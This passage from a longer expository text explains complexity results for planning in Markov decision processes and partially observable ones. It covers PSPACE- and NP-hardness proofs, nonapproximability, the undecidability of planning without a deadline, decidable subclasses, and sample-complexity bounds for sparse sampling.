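As with compact rules, the program can search the tree one branch at a time instead of storing all of it. It keeps the best result where the agent chooses and a weighted total where chance determines the observation. For the 128-state building and 30 steps, it has to store the beliefs along the current history, which take 30 × 128 = 3,840 numbers, and a few running totals for each step.

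These numbers also stay short enough to store. Each step multiplies probabilities by one entry from the transition table and one from the observation table, so if every entry has at most ten binary digits, a product has at most 600 after 30 steps. The program can skip the division in Bayes' rule, and each result then includes the probability of its history. So when the horizon is shorter than the number of states, the search fits in polynomial memory, and the problem is in PSPACE. A horizon of a million steps can be written in just 20 binary digits, but the current history and the numbers would then be far too long for this argument to work.

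### Why the problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE

The hardness proof uses the same game as the proof for compact rules, in which the agent's choices and fair coin flips set the variables of a formula. The formula is *quantified*, meaning its variables come in a fixed order, each preceded by "there is" if the agent sets it and "for every" if a coin does. With compact rules, the state can record every variable's value. Explicit tables would need a separate state for every combination of values, which is over a billion states for 30 variables.

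Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis avoid this by hiding part of the state. Suppose that the formula consists of m clauses, all of which must hold, and that each clause is a list of conditions of which at least one must hold. The construction then works as follows:

1. Chance picks one of the m clauses, each with equal probability. The agent doesn't learn which.
2. The variables come up in order. The agent's action sets a "there is" variable, and a coin flip sets a "for every" variable. The agent sees every value.
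3. The state keeps track of the chosen clause, the current variable, its value, and whether the chosen clause already holds. It doesn't record earlier values.
4. After the last variable, the agent earns 1 point if the chosen clause holds and nothing otherwise.

With m clauses and n variables, this takes about 4mn states. For 20 clauses and 30 variables, that is 2,400 states, and the process ends after about 30 steps. The agent's history contains all the variables' values even though the state doesn't, so the agent can take every earlier coin flip into account.

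If the formula is true, the agent can respond to any coin flips so that all the clauses hold, including the hidden one picked at the start, and its expected reward is 1. If the formula is false, every policy leaves at least one clause unsatisfied for some run of coin flips. That clause may be the hidden one, so the expected reward is less than 1. A fast planner could therefore determine whether any given quantified formula is true, and so solve every problem in PSPACE.

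In the formula "for every y there is an x such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)", both clauses hold exactly when x and y have different values. The formula is true because x can always take the opposite value to y. A coin flip sets y, and the agent sees the result, gives x the opposite value, and earns 1 point every time.

If the order is swapped, so that the formula begins "there is an x such that for every y", the agent has to set x before the coin flip. Half the time y comes out the same as x, and then exactly one of the two clauses fails. Half of those times, the failed clause is the hidden one. The agent therefore earns a point with probability 0.75 whatever it does, and the formula is false.

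This example also shows why the agent must see y but not the chosen clause. If it could see the clause, it would set x to true for "x or y" and to false for "not x or not y", and would earn 1 point every time even though the second formula is false. If it could not see y, it would get only 0.75 on the first formula, even though that formula is true.

### Full sight, no sight and partial sight

Seeing more never makes an agent do worse, since it can ignore the extra information. But as the agent sees more, planning first gets harder and then gets easier. The table covers problems given as explicit tables with a horizon shorter than the number of states, and gives the size of a policy for 30 steps in the 128-state building.

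| What the agent sees | Size of a policy | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A list of 30 actions | NP-complete |
| One of two observations at each step | A tree of 1.07 billion actions | PSPACE-complete |
| The whole state | A table of 3,840 actions | P-complete |

Planning without observations is easier than planning with partial observations because a blind agent's plan is a short, fixed list of actions. Anyone can check how good the plan is by updating the initial belief once per step. For the small building, this takes about 128² × 30, or half a million, multiplications. The list is therefore a short proof that a given reward is achievable, which places the problem in NP. The problem is also NP-hard, by the reduction from satisfiability with a hidden condition. With partial observations, the best policy may need a different action for each of exponentially many histories, and nobody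 knows how to write a short proof of what it achieves.

A visible state makes planning easier because it already contains everything that matters, so the agent can forget its history. In the formula example, two histories can end in the same hidden state but require different actions later, because the agent has seen different values along the way.

In practice, designers often limit what an agent that sees only part of the state can remember. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, discusses *stationary* policies, which always give the same action for the same observation. Such a policy is short enough to write down and check, so deciding whether any of them achieves a positive reward is NP-complete rather than PSPACE-complete. The best stationary policy may be much worse than the best policy with full memory, though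 sometimes very little memory is enough. The paper mentions a maze, well known in the field, in which an agent needs only one bit of memory to act optimally.

Planning gets even harder when several agents cooperate and each sees only part of the situation. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that this kind of planning is NEXP-complete for two or more agents with a horizon shorter than the number of states. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve every such problem, whereas nobody has proved this for a single agent with partial sight. The result holds even if the agents' combined observations always reveal the whole state. The proof reduces the problem of tiling a huge board, with rules about which tiles may be neighbours, to a planning problem for two agents. Each agent receives the position of a randomly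 chosen square and has to name a tile for it without knowing the other's position. The agents are certain to avoid a penalty only if they have agreed beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole board. A board whose side length takes 20 binary digits to write can have about a trillion squares, but the planning problem stays small because the state never stores the positions in full. The branch-by-branch search that works for one agent fails here because an agent must act the same way in all situations that look the same to it, whatever its partner has seen.

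### Settling for a nearly optimal plan

The 1987 proof does not rule out that near-optimal planning is easy, because an agent may still succeed almost always when the quantified formula is false. With 20 clauses and 15 coin flips, for example, a policy could fail on only one clause and one sequence of flips, which has probability 1/(20 × 2^15), or one in 655,360. A planning error of 1% would hide the difference between this policy and one that never fails. Tseng's algorithm for visible MDPs with a distant deadline benefits from ignoring such small differences.

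Lusena and colleagues showed that hidden-state problems offer no such escape in general. They consider polynomial-time algorithms that guarantee at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best possible value for every problem with non-negative rewards, where ε is any fixed number from 0 up to but not including 1. Even a guarantee of 1% of the optimum counts. The results for finite horizons are:

| Type of policy | What a fast algorithm cannot guarantee | Unless |
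|---|---|---|
| One action per observation | A policy within a fixed fraction of the best of its type | P = NP |
| One action per observation and time step, even if the agent sees nothing | The same | P = NP |
| Any use of the full history | An estimate of the best value within a fixed fraction | P = PSPACE |

The last result is about estimating a value rather than outputting a policy, because a policy that uses the full history can be exponentially large, and no fast algorithm could write out one that large.

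For policies with one action per observation, the proof uses a process that goes through a formula, and the agent must give a variable's value each time the variable comes up. The agent sees only the variable's name, so it always gives the same variable the same value. If its values satisfy the formula, it earns a large reward, and otherwise it earns 1 point. To rule out a guarantee of 1% of the best possible reward, the proof sets the large reward to 200. An algorithm with this guarantee would find a policy worth at least 2 points whenever the formula can be satisfied, and every such policy earns the full 200, so the algorithm would solve satisfiability. The same argument shows that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a policy of this type that is at least as good as the average one.

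An agent that sees nothing can still give different answers at different times, so Lusena and colleagues test it repeatedly. In each test, they choose a clause of a logical formula at random, hide the choice from the agent, and check whether the agent's assignment satisfies the clause. If no assignment satisfies all m clauses, the agent passes each test with probability at most 1 − 1/m. The agent takes m² tests in a row and gets a reward only if it passes them all. With 20 clauses there are 400 tests, and its chance of passing them all is at most about one in a billion. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, the agent can pass every test. If an estimate of the agent's best chance of passing them all were always within 0.4 of the truth, it would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

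Repetition alone doesn't work for quantified formulas, because a false one may cause a failure so rarely that the planner would need exponentially many copies. The proof instead starts from Adi Shamir's 1992 result on interactive proofs, which implies that any PSPACE problem can be translated into a formula game that an agent playing against coin flips either wins almost always or loses almost always. The process must then check the whole formula rather than one clause, but it has too few states to store all the values. It therefore requires the agent to repeat them and stores only one, which is picked at random and hidden from the agent. If the agent changes that value, it earns nothing in any later round.

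The agent can still gain by lying for a while, but the proof limits the total gain to 2n points for n variables, however many rounds there are. Suppose there are 30 variables and 1,000 rounds, and the agent wins the underlying game with probability either above 1 − 2^−10 or below 2^−10. The best expected total is then more than 999 points in the first case and less than 61 in the second, so even a rough estimate of it is enough to determine which case holds.

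Lusena and colleagues showed that approximation gets no easier if we ask for a value within a fixed number of points of the optimum instead of a fixed fraction, when rewards can be arbitrarily large. If an algorithm is always within 1 point, we can multiply all the rewards by 1,000, run it, and divide the answer by 1,000, which gives an error of at most 0.001 points. This doesn't work if the problem fixes the scale, for instance because the value is the probability of reaching a goal. Lusena and colleagues note that in that setting, an earlier result gives good approximations when only a fixed number of states can share an observation.

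The size of the rewards also matters when the agent discounts the future. The result for blind agents extends to discounted rewards if the final reward is multiplied by a factor that cancels the discounting. With 20 clauses, 30 variables and γ = 0.9, this factor is about 10^567, and few real tasks have rewards that large. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ stays at 0.9, the discount horizon at an accuracy of 0.01 is only 66 steps, and for a fixed number of steps the search through histories takes polynomial time. But 66 steps with two actions and two observations give more than 10^39 histories, which is too many to search in practice.

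These theorems don't imply that fast algorithms do badly on most problems. Lusena and colleagues say that existing methods are both fast and close to optimal on many instances, but a designer most likely can't prove that a method will be both on every instance. Some methods compute values only for a grid of selected beliefs and interpolate between them, while others act as if the most likely state were the true one. Lusena and colleagues conclude that testing such methods on actual problems may be the most appropriate way to judge them, and they advise developers not to spend time looking for a general algorithm that guarantees both speed and quality.

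## Why can no algorithm solve every hidden-state problem that has no time limit?

With a deadline, a program can always solve a hidden-state problem by searching through every possible history, although this may take far too long in practice. Without a deadline, the search may never end. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis left the complexity of that case open in 1987. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) settled it by proving that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP and every threshold, whether some plan reaches the goal with probability above the threshold. The problem is therefore *undecidable*, which means that any program for it will give a wrong answer or run forever on some inputs, however much time and memory it has. An EXPTIME-complete problem, by contrast, has an algorithm that always finishes with the right answer, even if it is very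 slow.

### Plans as strings of symbols

The proof uses *probabilistic finite automata*, which Michael Rabin began to study in 1963. A probabilistic finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string of symbols from left to right. Each symbol has its own table of transition probabilities, from which the machine draws its next state at random. Some states are "accepting", and the machine accepts a string if it is in one of them at the end. Let π be the list of starting probabilities, M_σ the table for symbol σ, and f a list with 1 for each accepting state and 0 for the others. The probability of accepting the string σ₁…σ_m is

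$$\pi^{T}M_{\sigma_1}M_{\sigma_2}\cdots M_{\sigma_m}f.$$

A POMDP in which the agent always gets the same observation is a probabilistic finite automaton. The actions are the symbols, and the goal is an accepting state that the process never leaves. A blind agent's plan is a fixed list of actions, which is a string. Some plan therefore reaches the goal with probability above 1/2 exactly when the automaton accepts some string with probability above 1/2. Deciding whether such a string exists, the *string-existence problem*, is undecidable. Planning for POMDPs in general is too, because an algorithm for all POMDPs would also work for blind agents.

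In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, Rote (2024) traces the history of the string-existence result. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda first proved it in 1969, although most later authors credited Azaria Paz, who reproduced their proof in a book. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched an independent proof in 1989, which Madani and colleagues later published in detail.

Planning without a deadline is undecidable even for a blind agent, one that sees none of the state. With a short deadline, the blind agent's problem is easier than that of an agent that sees part of the state (NP-complete rather than PSPACE-complete).

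### How coin flips can check a computation

Condon and Lipton started from *two-counter machines*, which have a finite program and two counters that each hold a whole number of any size. At each step, the machine checks which counters are zero, may add or subtract 1, and moves to another line of its program. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that these machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it eventually halts.

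The proof turns each two-counter machine into a planning problem in which the agent's plan has to be a complete record of a run that halts. The record gives the program line and both counter values at every step, with a value of 5 written as five identical symbols. The hidden state checks the record as the agent enters it. A fixed number of states is enough to check that the counters start at zero, that the program lines follow one another correctly and that the run ends by halting. It is not enough to store the counter values, which can grow without limit, so the process uses coin flips to check that they agree from one step to the next. In Rote's version, it compares a block of i symbols with a block of j symbols as follows:

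1. It keeps track of the difference i − j, but only up to multiples of 12. If the difference is not a multiple of 12, the result is "different".
2. It flips a red coin twice for each symbol in the first block and an orange coin twice for each symbol in the second.
3. It flips a blue coin and a green coin once for each symbol in either block.
4. A coin is "lucky" if it comes up heads every time. If the red or orange coin is lucky and the blue and green coins are not, the result is "different". If the blue or green coin is lucky and the red and orange coins are not, the result is "same". In all other cases there is no result.

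If both blocks have 10 symbols, the process flips each coin 20 times, so "same" and "different" are equally likely. If the blocks have 10 and 22 symbols, it flips the red coin 20 times but the blue and green coins 32 times each. The red coin is lucky with probability 2^−20, and the blue or green coin is lucky with probability at most 2 × 2^−32 = 2^−31. "Different" is therefore at least 2^11 = 2,048 times as likely as "same". Either result is very rare, but the process only has to count to 11 and remember which coins are still lucky.

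The process makes this comparison for each pair of successive counter values, adjusting for any addition or subtraction. It outputs "correct" if every comparison gives "same", "incorrect" if every comparison gives "different", and no verdict otherwise. For a record with no errors, the two verdicts are equally likely, but a single error makes "incorrect" at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct".

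Because most attempts end without a judgement, the agent has to enter the whole record many times. It reaches the goal at the first "correct" judgement, but fails permanently if ten "incorrect" judgements come first. With a true record, the chance of ten "incorrect" judgements coming first is 1 in 1,024, so with enough repetitions the agent succeeds with probability above 0.99. If the two-counter machine never halts, every record contains an error, and no plan succeeds with probability above 0.01. Raising the ten and the 12 brings these two probabilities as close to 1 and 0 as we like. An algorithm that could tell whether some plan succeeds with probability above 1/2 could therefore tell whether any two-counter machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

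The plans in this proof are extremely long. Rote estimates that a run of m steps needs about 5 × 4^(m²) repetitions of the record, or about 8 × 10^60 for a run of only ten steps.

A program can still confirm every "yes" by trying all plans in order of length until one beats the threshold. If no plan does, the search never ends. If a computable formula could take the problem's tables and give a length at which the search could safely stop, the program could also answer "no", and the problem would be decidable. Since the problem is undecidable, no computable formula can give a long enough horizon for every problem.

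### Seven states are enough

Planning with hidden state can be undecidable even when the problem is small. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) describes a machine with seven states, at most six symbols and fixed transition probabilities. The only input is the list of starting probabilities, which for a planner is the initial belief. No algorithm can always determine from that list whether the machine accepts some string with probability above 1/7.

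The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, in which we are given a list of word pairs and may use each pair as often as we like. The question is whether some sequence of pairs gives the same text when we join all the first words and when we join all the second words. This is undecidable even with five pairs. Rote represents each pair by a matrix, in such a way that multiplying the matrices joins the words. He writes the two letters of the alphabet as 11 and 12 and reads the joined texts v and w as decimals 0.v and 0.w. The matrix product then yields

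$$\frac{10^{-2|v|}}{99}-(0.v-0.w)^2,$$

where |v| is the number of digits in v. This is positive if the texts are equal and negative if they differ. If both are 1112, for example, the result is 10^−8/99. If w is 1111 instead, the decimals differ by 0.0001, whose square is 10^−8, and the result is negative. Further steps turn the matrices into tables of probabilities, with 1/7 taking the place of zero.

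A longer matching text gives a smaller positive result, so a successful plan may exceed 1/7 by only a tiny amount. By itself, this construction proves undecidability only for exact thresholds. Condon and Lipton's proof is stronger because it leaves a wide gap between success and failure.

### Which objectives the theorem covers

Madani and colleagues proved that planning is undecidable when the aim is to maximize total reward (with or without discounting), to maximize average reward, or to avoid bad states. The undiscounted cases follow easily from the problem of reaching a goal. If the agent earns 1 point on reaching the goal, its expected total reward is its probability of success. Its expected long-run average reward is the same probability if it instead earns 1 point for every step it spends at the goal.

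With discounting, success late in a long plan is worth very little, but a threshold of zero can still detect it. Suppose the agent has an extra action that ends the process and earns 1 point if the automaton is in an accepting state and loses 1 point if it isn't. Nothing else earns or costs anything. If the agent ends the process after t steps and the automaton accepts those t symbols with probability p, the expected discounted reward is

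$$\gamma^{t}(2p-1).$$

This is above zero exactly when p is above 1/2, so deciding whether an agent can expect more than zero points is as hard as the string-existence problem.

A similar construction works for avoiding bad states. At each step the process ends with probability 1 − γ, and when it does, it is equally likely to end in a bad state or a safe one. The agent can also end the process itself, in which case it is safe only if the automaton is in an accepting state. If the agent plans to do this after t steps, and the automaton would then be in an accepting state with probability p, the agent's chance of staying safe is 1/2 + γ^t(p − 1/2), which is above 1/2 exactly when p is.

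### Estimating the value instead

Madani and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 1999 paper that their results also apply to approximation. The abstract of the journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), limits this claim to undiscounted objectives. The limit is necessary because a program can approximate the discounted value of any POMDP by ignoring rewards beyond the discount horizon for the required accuracy and solving the finite problem that remains. This takes a finite but possibly enormous amount of time. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) applies the same method to several ways of weighing risk as well as to expected reward.

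By repeating the calculation with smaller and smaller errors, the program narrows the interval around the true value. This eventually settles every threshold question except those where the value exactly equals the threshold. In the example with the extra action, the value is exactly zero if the automaton accepts no string with probability above 1/2. Every interval then contains zero, and the program can never rule out that some very long plan earns a tiny positive number of points. An agent that wanted a good plan would lose almost nothing by ignoring that possibility.

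When the aim is to reach a goal and there is no discounting, no algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the best probability of success that is off by less than 1/2, which is the error bound you get by always guessing 1/2. If one could, it could distinguish cases where the probability is close to 1 from cases where it is close to 0, which Condon and Lipton proved impossible. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) states the result with a gap between 1/3 and 2/3.

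A program can compute the best probability of reaching the goal within 10 steps, 100 steps and so on. These lower bounds rise towards the true value, but the program can't in general compute how far they are from it. Two widely used verification programs, PRISM and Storm, also compute upper bounds, but Fijalkow and colleagues point out that the upper and lower bounds are not guaranteed to meet.

*The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) explains that the long-run average is just as hard to estimate. It is the limit of the best average over n steps as n grows, and also the limit of the discounted value, scaled by 1 − γ, as γ approaches 1. A program can approximate the value for any particular n or γ, but no algorithm can determine for every problem how large n must be, or how close γ must be to 1, to approximate the long-run average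 to a given accuracy.

Avoiding bad states is an exception among the undiscounted objectives. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) gives algorithms that approximate the best probability of avoiding them, and Fijalkow and colleagues cite the result as holding for all POMDPs. The 2003 abstract is therefore worded too broadly if it is meant to include this objective.

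| Objective | Is the value above a given threshold? | Can a program approximate the value to any accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted total reward | Undecidable | Yes |
| Probability of reaching a goal | Undecidable | No |
| Long-run average reward | Undecidable | No |
| Probability of avoiding bad states | Undecidable | Yes |

### Certain success and limited memory

Some questions about reaching a goal remain decidable, such as whether a policy can reach it with probability exactly 1. To answer this, a program only has to track which states are possible, not how likely each one is. The number of sets of possible states is finite, about 3.4 × 10^38 for the 128-state building. Deciding whether such a policy exists is EXPTIME-complete.

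Whether an agent can get arbitrarily close to probability 1 is a different question, and it is undecidable. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a small problem for a blind agent. In terms of the robot, suppose each attempt to pick up the key works half the time, the robot can't tell whether it has the key, and it can't come back once it leaves for the door. If it leaves after ten attempts, it succeeds with probability 0.999. Each further attempt raises the probability, but no plan succeeds with certainty, because a robot that keeps trying forever never gets to the door. When the state is visible, an agent that can get arbitrarily close to 1 can also reach 1.

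Limiting the agent's memory makes all these questions decidable. A policy with a fixed number of memory states consists of finitely many probabilities, so one that beats a threshold exists exactly when a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Algorithms for that problem exist, although nobody knows whether it is in NP. Asadi and colleagues proved that deciding whether these policies can get arbitrarily close to 1 is NP-complete.

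No single policy can serve as evidence in their proof. A robot with no memory could leave at each step with a small probability δ and otherwise try to pick up the key. It would then succeed with probability (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is 0.998 for δ = 0.001 and rises towards 1 as δ shrinks. But if δ is zero, the robot never leaves and always fails. The proof therefore describes a family of policies by giving each action a rank k and choosing it with probability proportional to ε^k. In the robot's case, trying for the key has rank 0 and leaving has rank 1, so shrinking ε makes leaving rarer and success more likely.

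An agent can always get as close as it likes to the best long-run average with some finite amount of memory, but no algorithm can work out from the tables how much memory is enough. If one could, a program could search all policies of that size and approximate the best average, which the general theorem rules out.

### Classes of problem that algorithms can handle

Since 2024, theorists have found several classes of POMDP to which the general theorem doesn't apply. In *revealing* POMDPs, at every step the agent has some chance of learning the exact state. One example is a robot whose position sensor works 10% of the time and is never wrong when it works. The chance that the sensor fails 100 times in a row is about 0.00003. *Revelations* (2024) introduced classes of this type, and *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) showed that an exponential-time algorithm can answer threshold questions about reaching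 a goal.

Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie proved in September 2026 that approximating the long-run average in revealing POMDPs is EXPTIME-complete. The problem remains EXPTIME-hard for any fixed error below 1/2 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. To show that an algorithm exists, they compare two agents that start with different beliefs in a region where an agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. The second agent waits until it learns where it is, goes to a state where the first agent knew its position, and copies the first agent's behaviour from then on. The effect of the delay on the average shrinks over time, so the two agents can achieve the same long-run average.

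Fijalkow and colleagues study POMDPs in which the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state, so once the agent knows the state, it always will. One example is a robot that sees its position but doesn't know which of ten floor plans its building has. It fits because the floor plan never changes. Another is a version of the "tiger" problem, in which one of two doors hides a tiger and the agent can listen for as long as it likes before opening one, which ends the game. For this class, an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal to any accuracy, even though the agent may pass through infinitely many beliefs. The algorithm takes triply exponential time, and nobody knows whether a much faster one exists.

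Some other problems are manageable because the influence of the starting belief fades over time. *Uniform Value and Decidability in Ergodic Blind Stochastic Games* (2024) shows that a program can approximate the long-run average for blind agents under such a condition, although the exact threshold question remains undecidable. *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026) extends the approach to two-player games if a program can compute how quickly the influence of the starting belief fades.

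The coin-flipping process in Condon and Lipton's proof doesn't belong to any of these classes. It has to keep track of which coins are still lucky for an unlimited time, and the agent must never find out which ones they are.

### Agents that stop, and single problems

The undecidability theorem is about plans of unlimited length, so it doesn't apply to an agent that is certain to stop within a known number of steps. If an agent in an undiscounted problem might run for more than 1,000 steps, a program can still find the best plan of up to 1,000 steps, but no general method can determine how much better a longer plan might do.

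The theorem rules out a single program that gives the right answer for every POMDP and threshold, but each individual problem can still be solved by some program. For one particular POMDP and threshold, the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. A person can often settle a particular case with an argument that suits it, such as showing that a robot must pass a landmark it can recognise. But for any fixed set of sound mathematical axioms, some cases have the answer "no" and no proof of it from those axioms. Otherwise, a program could decide every case by searching through possible proofs and possible plans at the same time.

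## Can an agent with a simulator avoid the cost by sampling?

An agent with a simulator can plan efficiently by sampling when there are many states, but not when the horizon is long. From its current state, it can simulate what might happen next, choose an action, and repeat this at the next state, without ever making a table of all the states. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the computing time per action need not depend on the number of states, even if there are infinitely many. But the time grows exponentially with the discount horizon, and they also proved that no planner that relies only on simulator calls can avoid this in general.

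### Sparse sampling

Their algorithm, *sparse sampling*, has two settings, a width C and a depth H. To estimate the value of a state with h steps left, it does the following:

1. For each of the k actions, it calls the simulator C times and gets C next states with their rewards.
2. It estimates the value of each of those next states with h − 1 steps left, in the same way. With no steps left, the estimate is zero.
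3. For each action, it adds the average reward to γ times the average of the estimates.
4. It takes the largest of these k results as the value of the state.

The agent starts with H steps left and takes the action with the largest result.

Suppose the robot is at the door with the key, the lock opens with probability 0.8 per try, and the settings are C = 5 and H = 2. If four of the five simulated tries open the door, the average reward is 0.8. The fifth leaves it shut, and from there the program simulates five more tries, of which, say, three succeed. The estimate for turning the key is then 0.8 + 0.9 × 1/5 × 0.6 = 0.908, while the true two-step value is 0.944. Driving away earns nothing within two steps, so the robot turns the key. The calculation takes 10 simulator calls at the first level and 100 at the second, and it would take the same number even if each action had a billion possible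 results.

### Why the number of states drops out

The algorithm only needs the average value of the next states, so it can work with a few samples even if they give a very poor picture of where an action may lead. The number of samples needed to estimate an average depends on how far the values can range, not on how many states there are. In Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk's two-step problem, the first action sets all the features at random and the second succeeds if a formula is true. Deciding whether success has a probability of at least one half is PP-complete. But 26,500 random settings are enough to estimate that probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, whether there are 30 features or 3,000. That estimate isn't precise enough to distinguish exactly one half from slightly less, which the exact question requires.

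The estimates at deeper levels are also uncertain, so errors could build up on the way back to the current state. Let λ be the largest sampling error allowed in any one average, and let α_n be a limit on the total error with n steps left. With no steps left the estimate is zero, so the error is at most V_max = R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest possible reward. Each step back adds a new sampling error and then discounts everything:

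$$\alpha_{n+1}=\gamma(\lambda+\alpha_n),\qquad \alpha_0=V_{\max},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha_H\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^H V_{\max}.$$

The first term stays small however deep the tree is, and the second shrinks as the tree gets deeper.

This works only if every average in the tree is accurate. The chance that a particular one is off by more than λ is at most e to the power −λ²C/V_max², and the tree contains about (kC)^H averages. For a fixed depth, increasing C makes each failure exponentially less likely but adds only polynomially many averages, so some finite C is large enough. The number of states appears nowhere in this calculation. (Kearns and colleagues assume that a program can refer to any state in one unit of time. Without that assumption, the cost of a call grows with the length of a state's name, which is 30 bits for the robot.)

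### What the guarantee costs

To guarantee that the agent's expected total reward is within ε of the best possible from every state, Kearns and colleagues use these settings:

$$\lambda=\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}{4},\qquad H=\left\lceil\log_\gamma\frac{\lambda}{V_{\max}}\right\rceil,\qquad C=\frac{V_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2}\left(2H\ln\frac{kHV_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2}+\ln\frac{R_{\max}}{\lambda}\right).$$

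The running time per action is O((kC)^H). For two actions, a maximum reward of 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the numbers are:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| V_max | 10 |
| Allowed sampling error λ | 0.00025 |
| Depth H | 101 |
| Width C | about 8.6 × 10^12 |
| Bound (kC)^H | about 10^1337 |

The allowed error is so small because the agent can make a similar mistake at every step, and the losses accumulate. With these settings, each estimate at the root is within 0.0025 of the true value, so the chosen action is at most 0.005 worse than the best one. Over an endless run, these losses can add up to 0.05 points. The remaining 0.05 allows for the rare cases when sampling fails, which happens with probability at most 0.00025 per decision.

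The bound of 10^1337 holds for every MDP, and typical problems need far less. For the thirty-feature robot, value iteration would reach the same accuracy in 72 rounds, or about five minutes at four seconds per round. Sampling with this guarantee takes less computation than value iteration only for problems with more than about 4,400 yes/no features. If each action has only two possible results, the full lookahead tree to depth 101 has 4^101 branches, about 6 × 10^60, so there is no point in sampling each action trillions of times.

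Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to save work. A program can merge nodes at the same level that stand for the same state, so that no level contains more nodes than there are reachable states. It can prune branches, or replace the zeros at the leaves with an existing estimate of the value function. It can also sample less at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less. They report that multiplying the width by γ² at each level reduces the running time to its square root with little extra error. That result applies when ε is very small. In the example, with the same width at the root, the exponent falls only from 1,337 to about 875.

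With γ and ε fixed, the number of simulator calls is constant, so the running time is polynomial in the number of features, though it may still be too long to be practical.

### One rewarded leaf

The proof that long horizons unavoidably require many simulator calls uses a deterministic problem. The states form a complete binary tree of depth H, and the agent starts at the root. Each of its two actions leads down a different branch. One randomly chosen leaf gives a reward of 1 point, and all other states give 0.

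Until the planner calls the simulator on that leaf, the simulator's outputs are the same wherever the leaf is. The probability of finding the leaf within m calls is therefore at most m/2^H, and without finding it, the agent can only guess which way to go. To do well reliably, the planner needs a number of calls proportional to 2^H.

Seen from the root, the reward is worth γ^H points. It matters at accuracy ε until γ^H falls to ε, which happens at

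$$H=\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\log(1/\gamma)}.$$

This depth is smaller than the one that sparse sampling uses. At ε = 0.1 it is about 22 steps for γ = 0.9, which gives 2^H ≈ 3.8 million calls. For γ = 0.99 it is about 229 steps and 10^69 calls. (At exactly this depth, an agent that ignores the leaf is still within ε of the best, so a strict proof needs a somewhat shallower tree. If the leaf is worth about 0.206 points, the agent has to reach it more than half the time. That leaves 15 levels and 32,768 leaves for γ = 0.9, but still 157 levels and about 10^47 leaves for γ = 0.99.)

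Unlike the PSPACE results, this theorem doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about complexity classes. But it assumes the planner can only run the simulator, not read its program. A planner that could read the program might find a line that identifies the leaf with the reward. Even that would not always help, because the program might place the reward at the leaf whose path encodes a solution to a logical formula, and then finding the leaf means solving satisfiability.

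### Has anyone closed the gap?

For γ = 0.9, the lower bound on simulator calls grows as (1/ε)^6.6, so each extra decimal place of accuracy multiplies the bound by 3.8 million. The upper bound for sparse sampling grows faster than any polynomial in 1/ε, because its exponent grows with log(1/ε). Kearns and colleagues left open whether some algorithm could use a number of calls polynomial in 1/ε for a fixed discount factor.

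*Nonlinear Monte Carlo methods with polynomial runtime for Bellman equations* (Beck, Jentzen and colleagues, 2023) appears to show that an agent with a simulator can plan by sampling in time polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. Sparse sampling is slower because each of its roughly log(1/ε) levels multiplies the computation by a width that grows as roughly 1/ε². Beck and colleagues instead write the n-th round of value iteration as a rough early round plus a series of corrections, each the difference between one round and the one before. The early rounds take little computation to simulate, so the method can sample them many times. The later corrections take more computation, but they are small, so a few samples are enough. The method uses M^(n−l) samples for the correction at level l, where M doesn't depend on ε. Each extra level therefore multiplies the computation by a constant,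 and the number of levels grows only with log(1/ε).

Their theorem bounds the number of simulated transitions by a constant times a fixed power of 1/ε, if there are finitely many actions, the rewards are bounded and the discount factor stays below some number less than 1. With two actions and γ = 0.9, M must be at least 1,600. Even if every action always gives a reward of 1, estimating the value to within 0.1 then takes 43 levels and, by their formula, about 10^150 simulated transitions. Each further decimal place of accuracy multiplies that number by about 10^77, so the power is about 77, far above the lower bound's 6.6.

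Papers disagree about this result. Meunier, Reisinger and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Learning for Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes via Multilevel Monte Carlo*, describe it as a polynomial bound for ordinary MDPs. Dam (2026), in *Second-Order Smooth Planning with Optimal-Transport Bellman Smoothing*, still writes that no such bound is known. The theorem as Beck and colleagues state it supports Meunier, Reisinger and Zhang's description.

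### Changing the objective

Planners can also get a much better guarantee by solving a slightly different problem. Grill, Domingues and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games*, a paper that dates from 2019, study agents that earn a bonus for acting unpredictably. The size of the bonus depends on a number τ, and the value of a state becomes

$$V(s)=\tau\ln\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)/\tau},$$

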